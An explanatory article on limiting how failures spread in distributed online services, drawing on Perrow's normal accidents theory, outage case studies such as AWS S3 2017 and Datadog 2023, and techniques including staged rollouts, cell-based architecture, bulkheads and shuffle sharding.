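# Decoupling distributed software with staged rollouts, cells and bulkheads

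## Why failures spread in distributed software

Distributed software consists of separate programs that run on many computers and exchange messages over a network. Nearly every large online service works this way, whether it sells flights, streams films or moves money between banks. This design lets a company add computers as demand grows, and lets one team change its program without rewriting everyone else's. It also lets faults spread, because a program that needs an answer from another cannot finish without it, and any program that depends on the first has to wait too.

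Decoupling means narrowing the paths by which failures spread. Engineers split a service into self-contained copies for different customers (cells), limit the resources any one part can use (bulkheads, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull), and release changes to a small group before everyone else (staged rollouts). One theoretical basis for these measures comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and ships. He concluded that in some systems, careful work on each part cannot prevent accidents in the whole.

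### The parts of an online service

A booking service might sell concert seats to 100,000 customers. In a busy hour they send it 10,000 requests a second, and each request takes 0.1 seconds. A request is a message that calls for one piece of work, such as holding a particular seat, and a reply. A server, meaning a computer or a program running on one, receives the request and usually sends several more, to the program that checks logins, the database that records which seats are free, and the payment company. Each of these is a dependency of the booking program, and most have dependencies of their own.

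The servers stand in data centres, which many companies rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) describes an availability zone as one or more data centres with their own power and networking, up to about 100 kilometres from the other zones nearby. One flood or power cut should not affect two zones, but they are close enough to copy data to each other within milliseconds. Three or more zones make up a region, and regions run almost independently of one another. According to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), on the blog All Things Distributed, Amazon's engineers also considered a seamless global network. The storage service S3 would have behaved as "one big S3", with the same data editable from any region, but the engineers saw that errors could then spread between regions too.

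AWS also separates the systems that configure and manage a service (its control plane) from those that handle users' requests (its data plane). To launch a new server, the control plane has to find a machine with room, attach a network connection and a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. A server that is already running belongs to the data plane and needs none of this to keep running or to reboot. AWS reasons that control planes are more likely to fail because they have more components, so it builds data planes to keep working with the last information they received. It calls this property static stability.

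A running service changes mainly through deployments and configuration changes. A deployment replaces the program on the servers with a new version. A configuration change alters only the settings or data that the program reads, such as a price limit or a list of blocked addresses. Engineers can often roll back either one, which means restoring the earlier version.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

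Perrow's *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It sorts systems along two dimensions.

Perrow defined complex interactions as those in which a component can interact with others "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". Some are unintended, and others are intended by the designers but occur so seldom that operators forget about them. Interactive complexity is a system's tendency to produce such interactions, and Perrow insisted that it belongs to the system and not to any part or operator. He called ordinary, expected interactions linear, and he thought they predominate in even the most complex plant, so systems differ only in degree.

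He illustrates this with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the warmth, ran through a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. No drawing of the ship would have shown this connection between cargo and engines, which existed only because they were close together.

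Tight coupling is the second dimension. Perrow borrowed the term from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that what happens in one directly affects the other. He gave several marks by which to know it:

- the process cannot wait until somebody attends to it;
- its steps must run in a fixed order;
- only one method reaches the goal;
- supplies, equipment and staff have little slack.

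He used "slack" to mean supplies, equipment and labour that a system can waste without serious harm. He also discussed buffers, backups and substitutes, focusing on when somebody has to think of them. In a tightly coupled system the designers must build them in beforehand, while in a loosely coupled one people can often improvise them. Even at Three Mile Island the staff could improvise a little. They kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool the core, and although one soon failed, the other ran for days. For software, it is more useful to define slack broadly, as any spare time, capacity or independence that lets a system absorb a disturbance.

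Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but linear. When a part gives way, the damage spreads, and everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take the class and the dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

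### Why Perrow thought some accidents unavoidable

Perrow argues that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at some time. Builders know this and add backups and alarms, which bring complexity of their own. A combination of failures that nobody imagined can still defeat these protections. In Perrow's example, two faults together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Perrow gives no figures for this, but a system of 1,000 parts contains 499,500 pairs of parts, and no test programme will try every pair, let alone every group of three.

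Complexity makes these failures surprising, and tight coupling makes them damaging. Operators need time to work out what has happened, but in a tightly coupled system the failure spreads in the meantime, and their first response may make it worse because they have misunderstood the problem. *Accidents, Normal* counts four interacting failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, the operators responded as they had been trained to, and over half the core melted.

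Perrow called such an accident "normal" because the possibility is built into the system. He did not mean that it is frequent, and he compared it with dying, which is normal although each person does it only once. His thesis is hard to test because it includes no accident rate, so any number of years without an accident would be consistent with it. It is therefore more useful as advice on where to look for trouble than as a forecast.

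Researchers also dispute how far accidents are unavoidable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, but reject his pessimism. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted handovers between sectors, and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Perrow had himself cited air traffic control as a system that became less complex and less tightly coupled. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, since Perrow considered accidents inevitable given a system's characteristics, and engineers can sometimes change those characteristics. The remaining disagreement is about what to give up, because people build complex, tightly coupled systems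 for efficiency and extra functions. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, whereas Perrow thought that society should abandon some technologies if it could not redesign them.

*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary with an aviation example, raises a smaller objection: complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cause nothing until some event sets them off. Software engineers can therefore intervene in both the structure of a service and the events that disturb it. Of those events, the ones they control most directly are their own changes.

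### How well online services fit the theory

Much of the complexity comes from shared databases. Suppose the booking company's finance team runs a report every evening. The report program and the reservation program never exchange a message, but both read the same database. A heavy report can therefore slow reservations, and the reservation team will find nothing wrong in its own code. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, considers the possible states of the big cloud networks too numerous, and in part too unknowable, for engineers to anticipate every failure. A system can also fail when none of its parts is broken. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) examines the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and attributes it to interactions among trading programs under separate management, not to bugs in any of them.

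Automatic failover, in which software moves traffic away from a failed server or zone without human action, fits both dimensions. If the booking service runs in three zones, each handles about 3,300 requests a second. When one zone fails, the other two must each take 5,000 within seconds, which is 50% more. Customers may notice little if those zones already have enough spare capacity, but otherwise the failover itself overloads them. AWS advises its customers to keep the extra servers running in advance, because launching them during a failure depends on the control plane. Failover is also the kind of interaction that designers intend but operators rarely see. A slide by the computer scientist David Patterson, published by USENIX, the computer-systems association, includes this among Perrow's lessons for computing: emergency systems are often flawed, and normal operation hides their errors.

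Zones are separate only in the ways that engineers have made them separate. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, spreading a service over several zones gave no protection in the AWS outage of October 2025 because the zones shared a control plane and the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names into network addresses.

Some changes reach every machine at almost the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, according to *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024). Morris and colleagues call the outage a normal accident in Perrow's sense, but it fits the tight coupling in his definition better than the complexity. Each computer received the same update and failed on its own, so the failure spread without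 any unforeseen interaction between computers. In that respect the case looks more like the dam than the reactor. The difference matters for the remedy, because a staged release can contain a fault that nobody understands yet.

In other respects, software is much more loosely coupled than a reactor. Operators cannot reverse a chemical reaction on request, but engineers can often roll back a bad version and restart the servers. They can queue some work, such as confirmation emails, for an hour without harm. One server can replace another that runs the same program, and an extra one takes minutes to rent. With static stability, existing servers keep working while the system that manages them is down. By most of Perrow's criteria, a well-built online service has slack that a nuclear plant does not.

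Rollbacks and restarts have limits. A rollback restores the program but not the data, so if a bad version of the booking service sold 400 seats twice, those seats remain double-booked. The rollback tools are also software, so an outage can disable them too. A restart helps only if the cause of the failure has gone.

In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) contrasted modular designs, in which parts within a module depend heavily on one another but the modules do not, with integrated ones. He wrote that integrated designs are often cheaper and quicker to build, but invite unexpected interactions and require tight coupling. He reported measurements by Alan MacCormack and colleagues of how far a design change in one component affects others. After a major rewrite, the Mozilla browser became more modular than a comparable Linux system, which suggests that a team can choose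 how tightly to couple its software. However, the measurements cover only source code, and two programs with well-organized code can still cause each other to fail through a database. Perrow also acknowledged that software failures had not yet caused a catastrophe. He attributed the internet's robustness to its millions of different configurations, which meant that a worm might infect millions of computers but spare billions of users. The CrowdStrike outage also spared most computers, but its consequences were more serious than that implies, because the machines that failed included those of hospitals and emergency call centres.

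### Little's law and the speed of a failure

How tight is the coupling in a particular service? A formula from the theory of queues, Little's law, gives a first estimate. It relates the average number of requests in progress, *L*, to the rate at which they arrive, *λ*, and the average time each one takes, *W*:

*L = λ × W*

Over *T* seconds, *λT* requests arrive and each spends *W* seconds in the service, for a total of *λTW* request-seconds. Dividing by *T* gives *λW*, the average number of requests in the service. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided that the service finishes about as many requests as it accepts over the period. For the booking service, 10,000 requests a second at 0.1 seconds each means an average of 1,000 requests in progress.

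Each request in progress takes up memory, a network connection and often a thread (a worker that handles one request at a time) on a server. Suppose the servers together have room for 3,000 requests at once, three times the usual number, and half of all requests need the seat database. If the database slows down so that those requests take a full second instead of a tenth of a second, they need room for 5,000 at once instead of 500, and the servers run out of room even though traffic hasn't increased.

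If the database stops answering altogether, stuck requests pile up at 5,000 a second. Of the 3,000 places, the other half of the traffic needs 500, and database requests already under way hold another 500. The remaining 2,000 fill in 0.4 seconds. After that, customers who only want to read about a concert also get errors, although their requests never touch the database. Doubling the number of places to 6,000 delays these errors to one second. No operator can diagnose a fault in that time, so slack in software has to include boundaries that act automatically as well as spare machines.

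An engineer decoupling such a service would naturally start by finding what its parts share, because a boundary does little good if both sides depend on the same database. The next steps are to divide customers among separate copies of the service, then limit the resources each call or customer can use within a copy. A gradual release can then confine a bad change to one copy, provided the problem is detected quickly enough to halt the release before it reaches the others. The last step is to test these protections by deliberately causing failures.

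## Finding what the parts of a system share

Before engineers draw boundaries inside a service, they have to decide how large a blast radius to accept, meaning the share of users, requests or machines that a single failure can affect. The booking company might accept losing a third of its requests for a minute while traffic moves out of a failed zone, but it would not accept losing all of them because someone mistyped a price limit. Its engineers can then look for anything that would let a failure spread further than the company accepts, usually something that supposedly separate parts share.

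Many of these shared things never appear on a diagram of the service because customers' requests do not pass through them, so it helps to work from a standard list. For each entry, an engineer writes down the largest tolerable blast radius and looks for circular dependencies, in which two systems each need the other to start. The limits below are examples for the booking company.

| Shared item | How it spreads a failure | Largest tolerable blast radius | Circular dependency to look for |
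|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Every server has the same bug | One zone | The deployment program runs on the servers it deploys to |
| Configuration | Every server reads the same bad value | One zone | The configuration service needs its own settings to start |
| Identity and login | Nobody can log in | New logins only | Engineers must log in to repair the login service |
| DNS | Programs cannot find one another | One zone | Repair tools look up servers by name |
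| Certificates (files that prove a server's identity, with an expiry date) | Many expire together | One program | The certificate server needs a valid certificate |
| Update channels | Machines install a bad update in the same hour | 1% of machines on the first day | The fix arrives over the network that the update broke |
| Operators' tools | One command acts on every server | 5% of one program's servers | The status page runs on the service it reports on |

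### Building the map

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, started a programme of this kind in 2022. It asked the owners of thousands of services what each service needs during deployment and while running. It called a dependency hard if the service cannot operate without it, as with authentication, and soft if the service can still run with reduced function, as with logging. Atlassian then sorted its systems into layers and allowed hard dependencies only on lower layers. This rule prevents circular hard dependencies, because a chain that always leads to a lower layer cannot return to its start.

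The existing systems broke the rule in many places. In fire drills, the networking team had trouble rebuilding the company's network, which was on layer 4, because the code that configured it was stored in systems on layers 17 and 36. Atlassian now copies critical code to a simple store on AWS. The company's normal builds use that copy, so staff would soon notice if it stopped working.

A survey finds only the dependencies that owners know about. Meta (2022) looks for the rest with BellJar, a test system that starts a service on machines cut off from everything else in the company. The owners list what the service may reach, and if it doesn't start, something is missing from the list or from their start-up procedure. The more common test, which removes one dependency at a time, misses any that engineers don't know about. BellJar showed that an upgrade from Python 2 to Python 3 had made some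 recovery tools depend on obscure services, and that permission checks had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. Meta also found that the dependencies that matter for recovering services differ from those it finds by tracing live requests. One reason is that caches (local copies of recent answers) can hide a dependency for as long as the copies last.

### Amazon S3, February 2017

Operators' tools belong on the list largely because of incidents like the one described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. On 28 February 2017, an employee was investigating slow billing for S3, Amazon's storage service, in the Northern Virginia region. The employee ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers but mistyped an input. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems. These were the index,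 which records where every stored object is, and the placement subsystem, which finds room for new ones. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown greatly in that time, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers could read stored data again by 12:26 p.m. The placement subsystem could recover only after the index, and S3 returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. Other services that kept data in S3 also failed, and customers could not launch new servers in the region.

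For the first two hours of the outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page because the program for editing the page depended on S3. Staff posted updates on Twitter instead. AWS later ran the program in several regions.

AWS also changed the removal tool to work more slowly and block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity, and it began checking its other tools for similar safeguards. These limits are more dependable than a warning to type carefully because they work whatever the operator types. AWS then brought forward a plan to divide the index into cells, partly because engineers can rehearse restarting a small part more thoroughly.

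### Datadog, March 2023

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had kept its regions much more separate than S3's subsystems were. *2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023), the company's own account, describes five affected regions on three cloud providers, with no direct connections between regions and no global control plane. All five failed within the same hour on 8 March 2023.

A security patch for systemd, a set of programs that manages most Linux computers, triggered the incident. Bernaille (2023) explains in *2023-03-08 incident* that installing the patch restarted the part of systemd that configures the network. In the version Datadog used, that part deletes any routing rules it does not recognize when it starts. It deleted rules that another program, Cilium, had added, which disconnected more than 60% of Datadog's machines from the network. New or freshly rebooted machines were unaffected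 because systemd set up the network before Cilium added its rules, so ordinary tests had never shown the problem.

Datadog normally released changes in eight steps, starting with experimental machines and then moving region by region, with a wait of a week to a month between steps. The patch bypassed this process because Datadog used the Ubuntu version of Linux, which installs security updates automatically by default. The default time was between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC everywhere, so regions that were separate in almost every other respect were set to update in the same hour. Datadog did not need the automatic updates, because its staged process already delivered security patches.

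Ubuntu spread the updates at random over the hour. If it spread them evenly, about half of the machines that would fail had already failed by 06:31, when Datadog posted its first public notice. If Ubuntu had spread the updates evenly over a week instead, only about 0.3% of those machines would have failed by then.

Shared systems also slowed the recovery. In a second post, Bernaille (2023) describes staff in the European region working at first without monitoring or access to the control systems, which ran on machines that had also lost their network. They had to restart the machines in a strict order, beginning with those that managed the others. On Google Cloud and Azure, restarting a machine also restored its data. AWS replaced the failed machines automatically, which helped with programs that stored no data, but it erased the local disks of programs that did. Tens of thousands of new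 machines then needed certificates and network connections at the same time. For nine hours, AWS's request limits blocked over 99% of attempts to create connections in the three worst-affected groups of machines. In Europe, Datadog reached a limit of 15,500 machines, which was documented but which nobody had checked. Quotas like these belong on the map as well, because a recovery may use far more of a quota than normal operation does.

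Datadog declared all its services operational after about 27 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Datadog outage* puts the lost revenue at $5 million. A later company account, de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski's *Failure is inevitable*, reports that Datadog lost 50–60% of its machines but customers lost nearly everything. Many of Datadog's programs showed results only once they had complete data, so they showed nothing when part of it was missing. An audit that counts only machines can therefore badly underestimate the blast radius for users.

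### Why identical copies fail together

Suppose each of the booking company's three zones is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together for 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one billionth. Now suppose they all run the same program, and a bug in it disables all three for just 0.001% of the time. The zones are then down together for 10,000 times as long as they would be if they failed independently. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several copies at once. Separate buildings and power supplies make it less likely that a single flood or power cut will disable all three zones, but they don't protect against the bug.

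One proposed remedy, N-version programming, is to have several teams write the program separately, run all the versions and use the majority answer. The reliability it promises depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

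Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults occurred across the two universities. Although they worked separately, the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision.

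Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may deliver less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some proponents of the method attacked the work, and the pair answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it does mean that anyone who multiplies failure rates together needs to show that the versions fail independently. For extremely reliable software that may be impossible, since Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at that level. The cost of writing extra versions was also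 an obstacle for decades. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have now made them cheap enough for people to experiment with again, although cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent.

Copies of a single program are a worse case than the students' versions because, given the same input and data, they will normally make the same mistake. Few companies will write a booking service three times, so the main way they can make copies differ is to update them at different times. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes how the company does this for the servers it rents out, releasing a new version to different zones in a region on different days. If the version fails in the first zone, engineers can withdraw it before it reaches the others.

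The delay between rollout stages helps only with faults that show up during it. Datadog introduced a faulty version of systemd gradually from November 2022, and every stage looked healthy because nothing restarted the network component on a running machine until March 2023. The company had staggered the installation but not the restart that triggered the fault. Engineers therefore need to stagger restarts, scheduled jobs and certificate renewals too. They can't stagger dates, so a program that mishandles 29 February will fail in every zone on the same day.

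### Running without the control plane

Some sharing is deliberate. A single control plane for many machines is easier to operate than several, and static stability limits the damage when that control plane fails. Each physical machine that hosts AWS's rented servers keeps its own copy of the information it needs to route network traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine does not receive updates about new servers or security rules, but its existing traffic continues.

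The more zones a service runs in, the less spare capacity it needs to handle the failure of one. With *n* zones, any *n* − 1 must be able to carry all the traffic, so the company has to pay for *n*/(*n* − 1) times the capacity the traffic requires. That is 100% extra with two zones, 50% with three and 33% with four.

An outage in December 2021 tested the design. An automated scaling job set off a surge of connections that overloaded the equipment between AWS's internal network and its main one (AWS, 2021). Servers that customers were already running continued to work, as did existing DNS entries, but for about seven hours customers had trouble launching servers and could not change their DNS entries. Containers (isolated packages in which programs run) also kept working, but customers could not restart any that stopped. Static stability keeps a system working only for a limited time, because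 machines eventually break and certificates expire.

A recovery plan can also easily depend on a control plane without its writers noticing. AWS runs the control planes of its permission system and its DNS service for most of the world from Northern Virginia. Creating a storage container in Europe also depends on Virginia, because container names must be unique worldwide. A company might plan to survive the loss of Virginia by setting up a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, in another region. But that step creates a DNS entry, so it could fail for the same reason as the original service. AWS advises customers to create such resources beforehand, as with spare servers.

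### Emergency access

People repairing a system need a way to access it that does not depend on the system itself. SC Magazine's *The continuity lessons of the Facebook outage* recounts that in October 2021, staff sent to assess the damage could not enter because their badges depended on the company's failed network. Customers can be locked out too. In November 2025, some Cloudflare customers could not log in to the dashboard because the login relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. In the AWS outage of 2021, the monitoring, the deployment tools and the support desk all depended on the congested network that engineers were trying to clear.

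The usual answer is a "break-glass" procedure, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It gives a few people an account that bypasses normal controls in an emergency. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* recommends protecting these accounts with a physical security key and sending an alert whenever someone logs in to one, since they would be as useful to an attacker as to an engineer. Meta is changing its tools to accept numeric network addresses so the tools can work without DNS. Datadog added manual bypasses wherever a circular dependency could block recovery, and gave each group of machines its own certificate server.

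Atlassian is warier of emergency-only routes and prefers recovery systems that staff use every day. This is safer where a company has the resources for it, because staff will discover a broken route before they need it in an emergency. Atlassian still keeps an emergency logging system on standby, and sends it a trickle of test messages to check that it works. The booking company could test its emergency account in a similar way by having an engineer use it once a month in a test environment with the normal login service switched off. This would reveal, for example, whether the account's password is in a vault that requires the normal login.

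## Dividing a service into cells

A cell is a self-contained copy of a service that handles a fixed share of customers and has as little as possible in common with the other cells. The booking company could replace its single service with ten cells, each with its own servers, its own database and 10,000 of the 100,000 customers. If one customer's requests crash every server they reach, or an engineer deletes a database by mistake, only a tenth of the customers lose the service. Spreading the service over three zones does not give the same protection, because a harmful request can reach servers in any zone.

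AWS's design guide *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) recommends cells mainly as protection against overload and faulty deployments. Cells are not meant to protect against failures outside them. If the payment company stops responding, customers in all ten cells cannot pay.

### Assigning customers to cells

The partition key is the information in a request that determines which cell handles it. AWS advises choosing a key that follows the "grain of the service", so that most requests need only one cell. Many services use the customer's account number, but this would suit the booking company badly because two customers in different cells may want the same seat, so the cells would have to coordinate on every sale. The customer's home city is a better key if the company stores each city's concerts in the same cell as its residents. Most people go to concerts near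 home, so most requests stay in one cell. If a city outgrows its cell, the company can add a second part to the key, such as the venue.

The company also needs a rule for assigning keys to cells. With a few hundred cities, it can list them in a table. A company with millions of keys may prefer to calculate the cell. It can convert each account number into an evenly distributed number (a hash), divide that by the number of cells and use the remainder. This spreads customers evenly but works badly when the number of cells changes. If a service grows from 10 cells to 11, a customer stays in the same cell only if both divisions leave the same remainder, which happens for one number in 11. About 91,000 of 100,000 customers would have to move, although moving about 9,100 would be enough to give the new cell an equal share.

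AWS describes a two-step method that avoids this. The service hashes customers into tens of thousands of permanent buckets and keeps a table that maps each bucket to a cell. Adding a cell then moves only the buckets assigned to it. AWS also recommends an override table that lets engineers send a particular customer to a chosen cell, for example to isolate someone whose requests keep crashing servers.

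### The router and other shared parts

A router in front of the cells reads the key in each request, looks up the cell and forwards the request. It is a single point of failure because every customer depends on it. AWS therefore recommends making it the "thinnest possible layer", with almost no business logic. If the booking company also used its router to calculate discounts, a bug in the discount code could stop sales in all ten cells.

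The router should also keep working without the control plane. In one of AWS's designs, the control plane writes the map of customers to cells to a storage service, and each router server keeps a copy in memory. If the control plane and the storage both fail, the router can still direct existing customers, though nobody can add a new city. The router needs a separate connection limit for each cell. Otherwise, requests waiting for one stuck cell could use up the connections that the other nine need.

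Cells usually share deployment tools, a control plane and often a login service. They also run the same program, although engineers can release a new version to one cell at a time. AWS encourages its customers to give each cell its own cloud account. Many quotas apply to a whole account, so with separate accounts, a cell that uses up its quota during a recovery does not use up the other cells' quotas.

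### The cost in capacity

Dividing a service into cells makes it less flexible. In a single pool, any free slot (room for one request in progress) can serve any customer. After the division, requests may wait in one cell while another has free slots. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) reviews a rule from queueing theory for estimating this loss.

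Little's law gave the booking service an average of 1,000 busy slots. Call this load *R*. If requests arrive independently of one another, the number in progress varies around *R* with a standard deviation of about √*R*, or 32. The square-root rule adds *β* standard deviations of spare capacity:

*s = R + β√R*

A larger *β* means fewer requests have to wait. The probability of waiting is roughly 1 − Φ(*β*), where Φ(*β*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *β* standard deviations above its mean. With *β* = 3, about one request in 740 waits. Now divide the load evenly among *N* cells. Each has an average of *R/N* busy slots and needs *R/N* + *β*√(*R/N*), so the total is:

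*N × (R/N + β√(R/N)) = R + β√(NR)*

The average load is the same as before, but the spare capacity grows with the square root of the number of cells.

| Cells | Average busy slots per cell | Slots needed per cell | Slots in total | Customers in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,095 | 1,095 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 130 | 1,300 | 10% |
| 40 | 25 | 40 | 1,600 | 2.5% |

Ten cells need 19% more slots than a single pool, and 40 cells need 46% more. Suppose the booking company chooses ten cells of 130 slots, or 1,300 in total. That is far fewer than the 3,000 places in the earlier example, but the extra places there did little to protect against a stuck database.

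The rule assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), that their durations follow an exponential distribution, and that each cell has one queue for all its slots. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out that the simple formula for the probability of waiting gives too low a figure because it ignores the time a queue takes to clear. An exact calculation for a cell of 130 slots gives a probability of about one in 400.

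Demand for concert tickets is also less regular than the rule assumes, because thousands of people may try to buy as soon as sales open. If the standard deviation were twice as large, each cell would need 160 slots instead of 130. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), a thesis on the rule, studies how to adapt it when demand is more volatile than expected. Spreading each cell over three zones, with enough spare capacity to handle the loss of one zone, would raise its 130 slots to 195.

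AWS's guide suggests a lower cost, and that an application on 30 servers might still need only 30 after it is divided into cells. That is true only if those servers already had enough spare capacity. The guide also lists fewer idle resources as an advantage of small cells, which is true of each cell, but the total number of idle slots across all the cells is higher.

### How large a cell should be

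A cell must be large enough for the biggest customer, or for the biggest group that has to stay together. It should be small enough for engineers to test until it breaks. The booking company can test a cell by simulating somewhat more than 1,000 requests a second, instead of the more than 10,000 needed to test the whole service. Once the company knows a cell's limit, it can grow by adding cells of the same size and never has to run one at an untested load.

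Dividing a service into cells does not necessarily reduce the total time that customers lose to outages. Ten cells might have ten times as many failures as one undivided service, each affecting a tenth as many customers, which would leave the total unchanged. In *Why use a cell-based architecture?*, AWS argues that cells do reduce it because engineers have tested each cell at its full size and have fewer machines to check and repair after a failure. This is plausible, but AWS gives no measurements to support it.

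In its guide, AWS asks teams whether they would rather have 5% of requests fail for every customer or all requests fail for 5% of customers. The booking company might prefer the first if the failures are random and brief, since a customer who tries twice then has a 99.75% chance of success, while a customer in a failed cell can only wait. Cells are more useful against failures that would otherwise spread to everyone.

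Cells also add expense and work. Tang, an engineer at Huawei, questions in *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems* whether a team can split a 100-gigabyte cache into one gigabyte per cell. Often it cannot, because every cell needs its own copy of the most popular data. Tang also points to the work of moving customers and of managing a hundred clusters of machines instead of one, and he advises against cells for small systems.

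### Moving customers and crossing cells

Customers sometimes have to move between cells, for example when a city grows or the company adds a cell. AWS recommends building the tools for this from the start and outlines four steps: copy the data to the new cell, make the new copy authoritative, redirect requests from the old cell, and delete the old data.

The second step is the most delicate because customers keep buying tickets during the copying, and the new cell has to catch up with those sales before it takes over. If both cells accept sales for the same concert even briefly, they can sell the same seat twice. The booking company could stop sales for that city for a few seconds, copy the last changes and then switch to the new cell. Some router servers may still have the old map in memory, so the old cell must refuse new sales and pass late requests to the new one.

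Other requests involve two cells from the start, as when someone in Leeds buys a ticket for a concert in Bristol. Suppose 10% of each cell's requests concern concerts in other cells, spread evenly over the other nine. The customer's own cell forwards the request and waits for an answer. If one cell hangs, about 11 requests a second get stuck in each of the others (1,000 × 10% ÷ 9). Those cells have an average of 30 free slots, so without a time limit all nine fill up in less than three seconds.

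AWS advises sending calls between cells back through the router instead of letting the cells contact each other directly, but the calling cell can still be left waiting for a reply. The booking company should have the router send the ticket request straight to the Bristol cell, which can send a record of the sale to the Leeds cell later through a queue. If the Bristol cell hangs, people in Leeds can still buy tickets for local concerts.

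A nationwide search has to query all ten cells. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are available only about 99% of the time. If one cell is down, showing results from the other nine, with a note that some concerts are missing, is usually better than showing an error.

### Shuffle sharding

Customers in the same cell still share its servers. Suppose a cell has eight servers, any of which can handle any request, and one customer sends a request that triggers a fatal bug. The first server crashes, and the customer's program keeps retrying the request on other servers until all eight have crashed. Engineers could limit the damage by dividing the servers into four fixed pairs and assigning each customer to one pair. The bad request would then cut off only a quarter of the cell's customers.

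Shuffle sharding gives each customer a different combination of servers, so that few customers share all of theirs. As AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains, eight servers can form 28 different pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). Suppose the harmful customer crashes both servers in its pair. Another customer, assigned a pair at random, could have:

- the same pair, in 1 case out of 28;
- one crashed server and one of the six working ones, in 12 cases (2 × 6);
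- two working servers, in 15 cases (6 × 5 ÷ 2).

Only one customer in 28, or 3.6%, loses both servers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. An earlier AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 pairs instead of 28 because it counts each pair twice, once in each order.

This benefit depends on clients (the programs that send requests) trying their second server when the first fails. If they don't, customers with one working server lose half their requests. The share of requests that fail is then 1/28 + ½ × 12/28 = 7/28, or 25%, the same as with fixed pairs.

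Even with retries, the remaining servers may not have enough capacity. If traffic is spread evenly over the 28 pairs, each of the six surviving servers must handle 29% more work. Clients must also retry only within their own pair, or the fatal request will spread to the rest of the cell. Several harmful customers can also defeat the scheme. For example, two with no server in common crash four servers, which cuts off 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21% of customers. Shuffle sharding does not protect against a faulty release that reaches all eight servers or a failure in a database they share.

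AWS developed the method for Route 53, its DNS service, because equipment to protect every customer's domain from attack would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns each domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS also ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. DNS suits this approach because its clients normally try another name server when one doesn't answer.

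Airbnb uses shuffle sharding to separate types of query instead of customers. *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction* (Zhang and Sahin, 2026) describes a gateway that carries more than 70% of the company's API traffic (requests from one program to another). About 600 modules share the gateway, and a single bad query could take down the whole gateway in 10 to 15 seconds. Airbnb divided it into 30 groups of servers, called shards, and assigned each type of query to two of them. There are 435 possible pairs, so the chance that another type of query has the same pair as a bad one is only about 0.2%.

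The arrangement added a component that every request must pass through, and engineers still took about three hours to handle a harmful query. Airbnb then added rules that let engineers block such a query or move it to its own shard, which cut the time to about ten minutes.

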